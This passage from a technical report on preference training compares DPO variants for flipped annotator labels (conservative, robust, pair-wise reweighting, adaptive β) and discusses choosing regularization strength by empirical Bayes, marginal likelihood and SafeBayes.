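where d is the number of dimensions. With the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, this exponential is about 0.02 at γ = 0.1 and about 10⁻¹⁰ at γ = 0.25.

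The flip rate ε doesn't appear in the second formula, so flips don't change the error the guarantee allows as long as ε is below the threshold. They do raise N, the number of labels it requires. For loosely packed or poorly separated clusters, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/(γ² · (1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms. By that scaling, the guarantee requires 2.2 times as many labels at ε = 0.16 as it does with clean labels, and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

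To test this, Im and Li fine-tuned language models on Anthropic's collections of statements about AI behaviour, reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The models stayed accurate at higher flip rates for statements about willingness to make acausal trades than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average representations of the two kinds of statement within each behaviour were 18.3 apart for acausal trades and 5.1 apart for removing safety precautions. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two kinds more widely for both behaviours and tolerated more flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less and tolerated fewer flips.

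Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and using a noise-robust method only if it is small. The measurement takes little compute, but the evidence for it comes from tasks much simpler than choosing between two long answers. Ranking accuracy is also a weak test of a language model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback. Reversing 30% of the labels reduced DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs only from 66.7% to 65.3%. But when a reward model judged the responses, DPO trained on the reversed labels won just 34.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, where 50% would be parity.

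Flipped preference labels shrink the fitted reward gaps at error rates well below those that reverse them, so a model can still rank responses correctly while learning to favor the better ones less strongly. A developer who only needs a ranking can often leave the flips uncorrected, but there is more reason to correct them when training a model to write.

### Two corrections for a known flip rate

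Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It applies label smoothing, which means treating each recorded choice as correct with probability 1 − ε instead of with certainty:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(β · Δ) − ε · log σ(−β · Δ)

As before, Δ is the margin, the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is lowest where σ(β · Δ) = 1 − ε, so the margin for a single label stops at

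Δ = (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε)

The team's double-labelled pairs imply that ε is at most 0.16 if mistakes are equally likely on every pair. At ε = 0.16 and β = 0.1, the margin stops growing near 16.6 nats, whereas ordinary DPO would have no finite optimum. Halving β doubles this limit to 33 nats, and raising ε to 0.3 lowers it to 8.5. A limit of 16.6 nats is still loose, because it lets training multiply the odds between the two responses by about 16 million.

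Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed robust DPO in 2024. It uses a weighted difference of the losses for the recorded and reversed labels:

L = [ −(1 − ε) · log σ(β · Δ) + ε · log σ(−β · Δ) ] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.16, robust DPO gives the recorded label a weight of 0.84/0.68 ≈ 1.24 and the reversed label a weight of −0.16/0.68 ≈ −0.24. If ℓ is the DPO loss on the true label and ℓ′ is the loss on its reverse, a correct label contributes 1.24ℓ − 0.24ℓ′ and a flipped one contributes 1.24ℓ′ − 0.24ℓ. Averaging these with weights of 84% and 16% cancels the ℓ′ terms and leaves ℓ, so on average robust DPO minimizes the loss that clean labels would have given.

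Conservative DPO doesn't remove the bias, because the flips have already pulled the labels towards 50/50 and smoothing pulls them further. The table shows the best margin at β = 0.1 when people truly prefer one response 90% of the time and there are enough similar pairs to average over.

| Labels and loss | Preference the model fits | Margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, DPO | 90% | 22.0 |
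| 16% flipped, DPO | 77% | 12.2 |
| 16% flipped, conservative DPO | 68% | 7.8 |
| 16% flipped, robust DPO | 90% | 22.0 |

For this pair, conservative DPO at β = 0.1 has the same effect as DPO on clean labels at β = 0.28. Conservative DPO is best understood as extra regularization, useful when training runs long enough for single labels to produce extreme margins. Robust DPO undoes the shrinkage, so with the right ε, a developer can apply the rule β₀/ρ without correcting for flips again, though ρ must still account for the random error that remains in the fitted rewards.

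That random error can be large. At ε = 0.4, the two weights are 3 and −2, so successive labels can push the model equally hard in opposite directions. When the margin is zero, one label's gradient with respect to β · Δ has size 1/(2 · (1 − 2ε)), which is 0.74 at ε = 0.16 and 2.5 at ε = 0.4, compared with 0.5 under DPO. For nearly even pairs, averaging the noise down to its level under clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. Im and Li's analysis has the same factor, and no choice of loss avoids it, because the flips have destroyed that much information.

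Xu and colleagues compare the methods by how strongly each pair pushes on the model. Every gradient is β times a weight times the direction that favours the recorded choice. If the model gives that choice a probability of p, the weight is 1 − p for DPO, 1 − p − ε for conservative DPO and 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) for robust DPO. Their own method uses the exact probability of the recorded label, (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p), with a separate ε for each pair. At a common ε = 0.16, the weights are:

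| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| 84% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The top row matters most for flipped labels. A label to which the model assigns a very low probability is more likely to be wrong, yet DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO all push hardest on it. Only the exact probability reduces the push on such a label. In the bottom row, robust DPO's push never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), even when the model already predicts the label. If the model can fit a pair separately, the loss therefore keeps falling without limit as the margin grows, which worsens the problem of having one label per pair.

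In experiments, robust DPO has usually done better than ordinary DPO, and conservative DPO has done worse. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on summaries and dialogue with 20% to 40% of labels reversed, then had GPT-5.1 compare each model's outputs with those of ordinary DPO. Counting each tie as half a win, conservative DPO won 38% to 45% of comparisons and robust DPO won 61% to 71%.

Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate. After two passes through the data, the average win rate against clean-label DPO was 36.8% for conservative DPO, 40.7% for DPO and 45.3% for robust DPO. After one pass, the figures were nearly equal, at 29.3%, 30.0% and 30.4%. This may come from the gradient weights. When p is 50%, the three gradients differ only by a constant factor, which an optimizer that adjusts its own step sizes mostly cancels. The losses start to differ in substance only as p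 moves away from 50%.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The team's 0.16 is an upper limit on its true flip rate, which could be much lower. Using it as an estimate is risky with robust DPO but merely cautious with conservative DPO.

Underestimating the flip rate is safer than overestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 0.05 but the team assumes 0.16. If the true preference on some kind of pair is 90%, annotators record it 86% of the time. Robust DPO with ε = 0.16 corrects this to (0.86 − 0.16)/0.68 = 103%, which is impossible, so the best margin is infinite. The same happens for every kind of pair with a recorded preference above 84%. If the true rate is instead 0.16 and the team assumes 0.08, the margin for a true preference of 90% is 15.4 nats at β = 0.1, which is below the correct 22.0 but closer to it than DPO's 12.2.

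With conservative DPO, overestimating the error rate only keeps the model closer to the reference model. If no labels are flipped and the team assumes an error rate of 0.16, the margin for the same preference is 12.2 nats instead of 22.0.

Simulations by Luo and colleagues show that correcting for flipped labels makes estimates less accurate when no labels are flipped. They estimated the parameters of a linear preference model from 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, and measured error as the distance between the estimated and true parameters, divided by the size of the true parameters. With no flipped labels, the error was 0.16 for ordinary DPO, 0.31 for the exact probability and 0.45 for robust DPO, because the last two assumed a positive flip rate. With 20% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO had the largest error, at 0.56, compared with 0.29 for the exact probability and 0.30 for robust DPO.

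A developer who has only an upper limit on the error rate should therefore use a value well below it in robust DPO. None of these corrections removes errors that annotators share, and robust DPO makes them worse by strengthening whatever preference the majority recorded.

### Judging labels one at a time

A single flip rate can't show which labels are wrong. Several methods from 2026 try to identify them during training by checking whether the model's implicit rewards contradict a label.

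Even a developer who knew the true rewards could not always tell from a single label whether it had been flipped. Luo and colleagues consider a pair whose label is equally likely to be flipped or not. If the true reward gap is g, the best possible guess about whether the label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^g), which is 27% for a gap of 1, 12% for a gap of 2 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. They prove that finding every flip among n labels requires gaps of about log n. For the team's 50,000 single labels, that means gaps of about 10.8, which is far larger than in ordinary comparisons.

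*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) gives each preference pair a weight for each of three states: clean, flipped and tied. It takes the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation to get z. By default, the states' scores are z/0.55 for clean, −z/0.55 for flipped and −|z|/1.15 for tied, plus a constant for each state. A softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

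The corrected loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss on the recorded label, the DPO loss on the reversed label, and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero. The method blends this with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the corrected loss more weight when one state clearly dominates. It uses only ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training, while the model's predictions are still uninformative.

Subtracting the average can give the flipped state most of the weight even when the model agrees with the recorded label. Suppose the average implicit reward gap is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A pair with a gap of 0.1 has z = −1. If the three constants are equal, the flipped state gets a weight of 91% for that pair.

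Cho and colleagues tested how well the flip weights identify labels that they had reversed. Their score is the probability that a reversed label gets a higher flip weight than an untouched one, so guessing would score 0.5. When they reversed labels on hard pairs, the score was 0.29 with 5% of labels reversed, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%. At 5%, the untouched labels usually got higher flip weights than the reversed ones. In a separate test with 20% of labels reversed, the score was 0.73. On unaltered pairs, the flip weights also predicted disagreement with an independent reward model, with a score of 0.78.

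Reliability-weighted DPO, the method from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

Training uses a label as given when its weight w is 1, ignores it at ½ and reverses it at 0. Freely chosen weights could discount any label that conflicts with the model's preferences, so the method penalizes departures from 1. It divides each implicit reward gap by a robust standard deviation, without subtracting an average, and leaves w at 1 unless the result is below a negative cut-off, which is −0.85 with the settings for language models. With those settings, a pair whose scaled gap is −2 ends with a weight of about 0.64, and no weight can fall below 0.54, so the method can nearly ignore a label but never reverse it.

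Luo and colleagues compared both methods with the simpler corrections on UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates against DPO trained on clean labels for the same two passes.

| Method | No flips added | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO, true rate given | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, true rate given | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
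| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Both pair-by-pair methods seem unaffected by flipped labels, but detecting the flips can't be the main reason. Reliability-weighted DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. When Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, flipped pairs received no more correction than clean ones, yet its win rates were just as high. Cho and colleagues had found better detection, but they used a 7-billion-parameter model and recorded the weights during training.

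Both methods also beat DPO when no labels were deliberately flipped. After one pass, their win rates against the two-pass reference were 48.5% and 48.8%, compared with 37.8% for DPO. A second pass narrowed the lead to 3 or 4 points. The lead seems to come more from faster learning than from correcting wrong labels, though UltraFeedback's own errors may account for some of it. Ordinary DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label. Weakening or reversing those updates lets the model move further in the direction it has already taken. Cho and colleagues found that removing the reversal from their method lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, but reversal would raise the win rate this way even if many of the reversed labels were correct. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help to separate the two explanations.

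Going further in the same direction is risky when the model's initial predictions are wrong, for example because it has learned a shared bias. In the experiments above, with 30% of labels flipped, clean-label accuracy fell to about 61% under both methods, compared with 65.3% for ordinary DPO.

Qu and colleagues check the labels differently. Their method, PACMR-DPO, trains a small network to give each pair a weight between 0 and 1. They translate prompts into Chinese and back into English, and adjust the weights so that the updated model prefers the same response before and after the translation. With 20% of summary labels flipped, the average weight was 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. With 40% of dialogue labels flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the weights barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones. The method still won 62% of comparisons with ordinary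 DPO in that dialogue test, about the same as robust DPO.

### Settings that depend on clean labels

The team has no verified labels, so it can't reproduce results that depended on them for tuning. The clearest example is the simulations by Luo and colleagues, who chose every method's settings using a held-out 20% of the comparisons with unflipped labels. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the estimation error was 0.381 for reliability-weighted DPO, 0.385 for the exact probability with a single flip rate, 0.394 for PLC-DPO, 0.406 for robust DPO and 0.632 for ordinary DPO.

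Without that validation set, reliability-weighted DPO performs much worse. A fixed cut-off of 0.85, the value used for the language model, gave an average error of 0.502. With 10% of labels flipped, its error was 0.409, compared with 0.364 for ordinary DPO. A fixed cut-off of 1.25 gave an error of 0.241 at that flip rate, but 0.810 with 40% flipped. The best cut-off depends on the flip rate, which the developer doesn't know.

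For the language model itself, Luo and colleagues chose among three cut-offs by validation loss in a single run with 20% of labels flipped, then used the chosen value at every flip rate. Cho and colleagues used one preset for all their main results. In their tests, all 24 variations of individual settings beat ordinary DPO, with average win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. A team could copy that preset, but it may not suit data with different kinds of error.

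PACMR-DPO doesn't need clean labels to learn its weights. Qu and colleagues compared it with a version that learned from clean labels, and PACMR-DPO did better in five of six settings once ties were counted. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of choosing a small clean set that represents the whole dataset. They also used the judged win rate to compare three values of a confidence threshold and kept the best compromise, so their main results include some tuning that a developer without a trustworthy judge couldn't repeat.

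When labels were flipped at random in the simulations, judging each pair separately gave almost no improvement over a simpler loss that uses the exact probability with a single flip rate, ε. That rate is the loss's only unknown setting, and the team's agreement data at least limit its range. This loss would be the natural choice for the 50,000 single labels, with ε below 0.16.

### Changing β during training

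Other methods adjust β instead of changing the labels. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, began by training small Pythia models on the original pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset, and on easier pairs in which a weaker model's output replaced the rejected response. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered one model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher β helped on the easier pairs.

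Their method therefore raises β for batches with large implicit reward gaps:

β_batch = β_default · [1 + α · (M − M_avg)]

Here M is the average implicit reward gap in the batch, M_avg is its running average over earlier batches, and α is between 0 and 1. If β_default is 0.1 and α is 0.5, a batch whose average gap is 1 above M_avg gets β = 0.15. The method also filters out pairs whose gaps are far from the average. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% over DPO on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

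The changes in β are usually small because averaging over a batch removes most of the variation. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 64 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.125, so β typically moves by about 6%. Wu and colleagues found that using a separate β for every pair could make training unstable.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do use a separate β for every pair. They call their method ε-DPO, but the ε in the name is the size of a small test change to β, not a flip rate. Writing s for that size, the method estimates how the policy would look at β/(1 + s) and at β/(1 − s). It does so by moving the trained model's token scores slightly away from the reference policy's or slightly towards them, which requires no extra training. Then it sets the pair's coefficient as follows:

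- β/(1 + s), if the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one rise steadily as β falls
- β/(1 − s), if those odds rise steadily as β increases
- β, if neither is the case

With β = 0.1 and s = 0.1, the options for β are 0.091, 0.111 and 0.1. The average of the chosen values over the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

If we ignore the token-by-token approximation, this test depends only on the sign of the margin Δ. Changing β to β/(1 + s) multiplies Δ by 1 + s. If training has moved the model towards the recorded choice, Δ is positive and the odds of the chosen response rise as β falls. If the model has moved away from that choice, Δ is negative and the method raises β. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that pairs that required a higher β under the test had smaller average implicit reward gaps.

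They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length. Their method scored 46.4%, compared with 43.4% for β-DPO and 40.3% for DPO. The β-DPO and DPO scores came from earlier papers. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how any of these methods handles human mistakes.

β-DPO raises β when the model already agrees strongly with the labels, whereas ε-DPO raises it when the model disagrees. A flipped label would usually get a lower β from a pair-by-pair version of β-DPO and a higher β from ε-DPO. Both methods still beat ordinary DPO, which is possible because β has two effects on training.

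### Why a higher β can move the model further

Wu and colleagues describe a low β as allowing aggressive updates, while Lee and colleagues point out that raising β scales up the gradient. Both are right, but they describe different stages of training. A higher β keeps the converged model closer to the reference policy, but it also makes the early steps larger, which is why Kruzhilov's model hardly changed when β was very small.

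A small model of one pair shows where one effect gives way to the other. Suppose plain gradient descent trains on a pair with a single label, and each step moves the margin by k times the gradient, k · β · σ(−β · Δ). Treating the steps as continuous and solving for the margin after T steps gives

β · Δ + e^(β·Δ) − 1 = k · β² · T

While β · Δ is small, this reduces to Δ ≈ k · β · T/2, which grows with β. Once β · Δ is large, the exponential dominates and Δ is about log(k · β² · T)/β, which mostly falls as β increases. The table compares a short run with one 100 times as long.

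| β | Margin when k · T = 1,000 | Margin when k · T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.9 nats | 218 nats |
| 0.1 | 21.8 nats | 69 nats |
| 1 | 6.9 nats | 11.5 nats |

Raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the model more than four times as far in the short run but less than a third as far in the long run. Because β enters the equation through β² · T, lowering β by a factor of ten makes the early stage last 100 times as long. Im and Li's guarantee likewise covers a number of training steps proportional to 1/β², during which the loss stays close to its starting value.

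For a fixed number of steps, the margin is largest when β · Δ, the implicit reward gap, ends at 2. Developers can use this as a rough check without ground truth. If the average implicit reward gap on the training pairs is well below 2 at the end of a run, a higher β would probably have moved the model further, and the run provides little evidence about the strength of the prior. The margin peaks at a gap below 2 when similar pairs have conflicting labels, because those labels limit the gap that the model can reach.

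AdamW partly cancels this early effect, but not the differences between pairs in the same batch. A pair with twice the β of another has about twice the influence on an early update. In a short run, setting β separately for each pair therefore mostly weights the pairs. A developer can then make a suspicious label count for less by lowering its β, but in a run long enough to converge, they would need to raise it.

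The experiments by Luo and colleagues were probably closer to the short-run case. They used β = 0.01 and 621 updates, and the second pass through the data still raised clean-label DPO's win rate from 37.8% to 50%. At that β, the limit on conservative DPO's margin is 166 nats for ε = 0.16, and a run that short may never approach it. Conservative DPO's poor results in these experiments don't rule out a benefit in longer training.

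## Choosing the strength from the labels themselves: empirical Bayes

A developer can estimate the reliability ρ without verified labels by comparing the spread of the fitted rewards with the uncertainty in each one. This is an example of empirical Bayes, which estimates a prior's parameters from the same data the prior helps to interpret. The estimate depends on an assumed model of the annotators, and when that model is wrong, the usual method can greatly overestimate ρ. The method also estimates only ρ, so the developer needs another way to set the base coefficient β₀.

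### Subtracting the error variance

Suppose the estimated rewards of different responses to the same prompt have a variance of 2.0 and their average squared standard error is 0.8. If the errors are independent of the gold rewards, the variances add, so the gold rewards have a variance of about 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The reliability ρ is then about 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, and the rule β₀/ρ gives a coefficient of about 1.67 β₀.

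The developer can compute standard errors directly when several people label the same pair. If 15 of 20 people prefer y₁ to y₂, the estimated reward gap is log(15/5) = 1.10, with a standard error of about √(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52. When most pairs have only one label, the developer can refit the reward model on many random resamples of the comparisons and measure how much each score varies. Resampling whole annotators instead of single comparisons also captures the differences between annotators. A Laplace approximation, explained below, estimates the uncertainty from a single fit.

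These standard errors don't account for mistakes that annotators share. A reward model that has learned to give high scores to dead links will do so in every refit. If such a bias is unrelated to quality and contributes 0.3 to the apparent gold variance of 1.2, the true reliability is 0.9/2.0 = 0.45 and the coefficient should be 2.22 β₀.

The subtraction also fails if the reward model has already shrunk its scores towards the average. In the example, a Bayesian reward model with the right prior would multiply every estimate by 0.6. That lowers the variance of the scores from 2.0 to 0.72 and leaves each gold reward with a variance of 0.48. The developer would have to add these two numbers, rather than subtract, to recover 1.2. The shrunken scores are already the expected gold rewards, so the right coefficient for training on them is β₀.

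### The marginal likelihood

Subtraction is a special case of a more general method. Give the rewards a normal prior with a mean of zero and a variance of τ². The marginal likelihood is the probability of the recorded labels, averaged over all the rewards that this prior allows:

p(labels | τ²) = ∫ p(labels | r) · p(r | τ²) dr

The developer chooses the τ² that makes this probability largest. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), MacKay called this probability the "evidence" and used it to set regularization strength when fitting curves to noisy data. He credited the framework to Gull and Skilling.

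For comparisons the integral has no exact solution. The Laplace approximation finds the rewards r̂ that are most probable given both the labels and the prior, then fits a normal distribution around them whose width depends on how sharply the probability falls away. The result is

log p(labels | τ²) ≈ log p(labels | r̂) − Σ r̂²/(2τ²) − ½ Σ log(1 + τ² · h)

The first term measures how well the fitted rewards predict the labels. The second penalizes rewards that are large compared with what the prior expects. The last penalizes a prior that spreads its probability over many values that the labels then rule out. In this term, h is the curvature of the log-likelihood, with one h for each independent combination of rewards, and it is large when the labels determine that combination precisely.

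The table shows the three terms for 100 responses with the invented variances above, leaving out constants that don't depend on τ².

| Prior variance τ² | Prediction of the data | Penalty for large rewards | Penalty for a wide prior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −66.1 | −24.8 | −15.9 | −106.8 |
| 1.2 | −20.0 | −30.0 | −45.8 | −95.8 |
| 4.8 | −2.6 | −15.3 | −97.3 | −115.2 |

The tight prior scores lower because it holds the rewards too close to zero to fit the data. The loose prior fits the data almost perfectly, but the last term lowers its score by more than the better fit raises it. The maximum is at 1.2, the same value that subtraction gave.

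MacKay's framework also gives a way to find the maximum. Let γ be the effective number of parameters, meaning roughly how many of the rewards the data determine and the prior doesn't:

γ = Σ h / (h + 1/τ²)

At the maximum, τ² equals Σ r̂²/γ. In the example, γ is 60 out of 100, and this share, 0.6, is the reliability. If the developer starts from the tight prior of τ² = 0.3, the formula raises the next guess to 14.9/27.3 = 0.55. If the developer starts from 4.8, it lowers the next guess to 146.9/85.7 = 1.7.

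*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) uses the same condition for a regression whose prior is centred on a language model's guess instead of zero. Theory doesn't guarantee that the marginal likelihood has only one peak, but it had only one in every design the study tested.

### Priors for reward models

Most responses in a preference dataset appear in a single pair, so the prior has to connect them with similar responses. Chu and Ghahramani, in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), use a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar rewards. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which follows their Laplace approximation, assumes that people choose the option with the larger reward after normal noise is added to each. *Intelligent Exploration for User Interface Modules of Mobile App with Collective Learning* (2020)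 fits a model of this kind to preferences between app designs and sets its hyperparameters by maximizing the approximate marginal likelihood.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets prior scales for a Bradley–Terry model in the same way. In this benchmark, eight language models write mathematics questions and try to find mistakes in each other's answers. The log-odds that an answer survives criticism are the answerer's strength, minus the question writer's strength, minus an adjustment for the question. Without a prior, a model that always won would have an infinite strength, much as unanimous labels give DPO an infinite margin.

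Maximizing the Laplace approximation gave standard deviations of 4.5 for answering strength and 5.8 for authors' strength. Marro and colleagues fixed the scale of the question adjustments at 1, which they describe as arbitrary. The fitted model predicted 92% of outcomes on unseen questions, compared with 65% for a baseline that used only the overall win rate. That test doesn't isolate the effect of the prior scales. Each of the two estimated scales depends on only eight models, so the variance would be uncertain by about 50% even if those models' strengths were known exactly.

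Reward models for language models have far more parameters, but a developer can limit the Bayesian treatment to the last layer. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such a model, whose reward is a weighted sum of the features that a language model computes for a response. The Laplace approximation gives each reward a standard deviation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies this approximation to a last layer of about 512 parameters after ordinary training, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons people label next.

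This approach also gives a separate reliability for each pair of responses. If each weight has a prior variance of τ², the reward gap between two responses has a prior variance of τ² times the squared distance between their features. The reliability for that pair is then

ρ = 1 − (variance after seeing the labels) / (prior variance)

With the example's variances of 0.48 and 1.2, ρ is again 0.6. For a pair unlike anything in the training data, the labels barely reduce the variance, so ρ is close to zero.

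Some developers apply the approximation to LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model's frozen weights. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) describes choosing the prior by maximizing the approximate marginal likelihood or minimizing the loss on a validation set. Both methods keep the trained weights fixed, so the chosen prior changes the uncertainty of each prediction but not the central estimate. A developer who uses either one on a reward model still has to shrink the rewards or raise β. The marginal likelihood is also less trustworthy here. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) points out that nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, and that even the curvature usually needs a further approximation.

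The resulting uncertainties can still help against overoptimization. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied a Laplace approximation to a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected the best by proxy reward, which corresponds to a KL divergence of up to 8.4 nats. With ordinary scores, the gold reward eventually fell. Subtracting a multiple of each score's variance or standard deviation reduced the problem considerably. They didn't use the uncertainty to set β, and a developer without gold rewards would have to guess the size of the multiple.

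### When the annotator model is wrong

The marginal likelihood can only compare priors within the model that the developer has assumed. In the team's 2,000 double-labelled pairs, the two annotators agreed 73% of the time. Suppose the reward gaps between paired responses are normally distributed and annotators make no mistakes. A standard deviation of 1 then predicts 59% agreement, 2.4 predicts 73% and 5 predicts 85%, so the best estimate is 2.4. If the team instead assumes that annotators flip 10% of their labels, the best estimate is 5.4, which gives about five times the prior variance.

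*Optimal Estimation of Two-Way Effects under Limited Mobility* (2025) reports simulations in which choosing the amount of shrinkage by marginal likelihood was more sensitive to a wrongly shaped prior than choosing it by estimated prediction risk. A normal prior would have the wrong shape if, for example, most responses were about equally good and a few were terrible.

A wrong model can also make the posterior much too confident. Suppose people are evenly divided between y₁ and y₂, but the reward model can represent only an 80% preference for y₁ or an 80% preference for y₂. If 53 of 100 people choose y₁, the ordinary posterior odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour of the first possibility. A generalized posterior that raises the likelihood to the power w = ¼ reduces those odds to 8 to 1.

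Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in ordinary linear regression. In their main experiment, a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the predictors and the outcome are all exactly zero. On tails, the outcome is noisy and depends weakly on four predictors, while up to 46 others are irrelevant. The statistical model contains the correct formula for the average outcome, but it wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large for every data point.

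The posterior favoured complicated models full of irrelevant predictors, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the correct line and so ought to be harmless. Over the first 100 data points, its squared error was about three times that of the best available model. This happened because uncertainty about many coefficients makes predictions vague when the predictors are large and precise when they are zero. That pattern resembles the uneven noise, so the complicated models predict the distribution of the data well even though their average predictions are poor.

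Setting w by empirical Bayes didn't fix this. In a version with all 50 predictors always included, choosing w is equivalent to choosing the strength of the prior, as choosing β is. Empirical Bayes was the best method when the model was correct, but it regularized far too little when the model was wrong. More data eventually corrected the error, though it took more data when there were more irrelevant predictors.

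Preference data could have the same structure if annotators always agree on easy pairs and guess on hard ones. A reward model that assumes the same level of consistency on every pair would then overestimate their consistency on the hard ones. We don't know whether this would cause an equally bad failure, since the regression example was deliberately constructed and its designers call for more study of real data.

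### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy starts by writing the marginal likelihood as the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Maximizing it therefore means choosing the setting with the smallest total log loss when predicting each label from the earlier ones. Each prediction is an average over the posterior, which can predict well even when no individual model in the posterior does.

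Their method, SafeBayes, measures the loss of the individual members instead:

1. Choose a range of values for w, from 1 downwards. Their main experiment went down to 1/256.
2. For each w, go through the data in order. Before each new item, calculate the generalized posterior from the earlier items.
3. Draw a model from that posterior and calculate its expected log loss on the new item, averaging over all possible draws.
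4. Choose the w with the smallest total loss.

Suppose the posterior is split evenly between a reward model that gives the next label a probability of 90% and one that gives it 10%. Their average prediction is 50%, which has a log loss of 0.69. SafeBayes instead averages their separate losses of 0.11 and 2.30, which gives 1.20. If both models had predicted 50%, both calculations would give 0.69. SafeBayes therefore selects a small w when the posterior contains models that contradict each other.

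In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and in most cases only slightly worse when the model was right. It needed about twice as much data with the wrong model as with the right one, which is reasonable when half of the points carry almost no information. A second version, which scores the average parameters instead of random draws, did about as well.

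Ordinary cross-validation chose w well when it measured squared error but behaved "terribly" with log loss. A developer who tests a Bayesian reward model by the log loss of its averaged predictions could therefore have the same problem as one who uses the marginal likelihood.

Grünwald had earlier proved that SafeBayes finds the best available model in the long run if one averages the posteriors computed after each observation, and if the probabilities that any two models give the same outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. Preference models meet the second condition when their reward gaps are bounded.

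### Other ways to choose the weight

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, tested SafeBayes against three alternatives. ("Learning rate" is the usual name for w in this literature and is unrelated to the step size in training.) One matches the information gained from the data to what a correct model would gain, and another matches the posterior to the results of a reweighted bootstrap. The third, by Syring and Martin, calibrates the posterior directly by resampling the data many times, calculating a 95% credible region from each resample, and adjusting w until about 95% of the regions contain the original estimate.

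Wu and Martin judged the four methods by whether their 95% regions contained the right value 95% of the time. With mild errors in the model, all four usually worked. With severely uneven noise in a linear regression, only calibration reached 95%. Heavy-tailed noise made little difference to any method, although the bootstrap method's regions were sometimes too narrow.

Their logistic regression results are closer to the preference case, because Bradley–Terry is a form of logistic regression. When the true curve differed moderately or severely from the logistic one, all four methods did poorly. Changing w makes a posterior wider or narrower, but it can't move a posterior that is centred on the wrong value. Calibration reached 95% again only when Wu and Martin replaced the logistic model with a loss function that targeted the quantity of interest directly. SafeBayes still gave regions that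 were too narrow.

These results don't show which method predicts best, and Wu and Martin leave that question open. The choice of w hardly affected the accuracy of the central estimates in their linear regressions, which had four coefficients and at least 100 data points. It mattered much more in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, where the number of predictors was closer to the number of data points and the prior had more influence.

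Calibration matters for estimating ρ because the subtraction depends on accurate standard errors. If an overconfident reward model gave an average squared standard error of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the estimated reliability would be 0.8 and the coefficient would be 1.25 β₀, which is too low.

### A sequential score for DPO

A developer could adapt the idea behind SafeBayes to DPO as follows:

1. Start a separate training run from the reference policy for each of several values of β.
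2. Before a run trains on a new batch, record its average loss on that batch, −log σ(β · Δ), using the run's own β.
3. After one pass through the data, choose the β with the smallest total loss.

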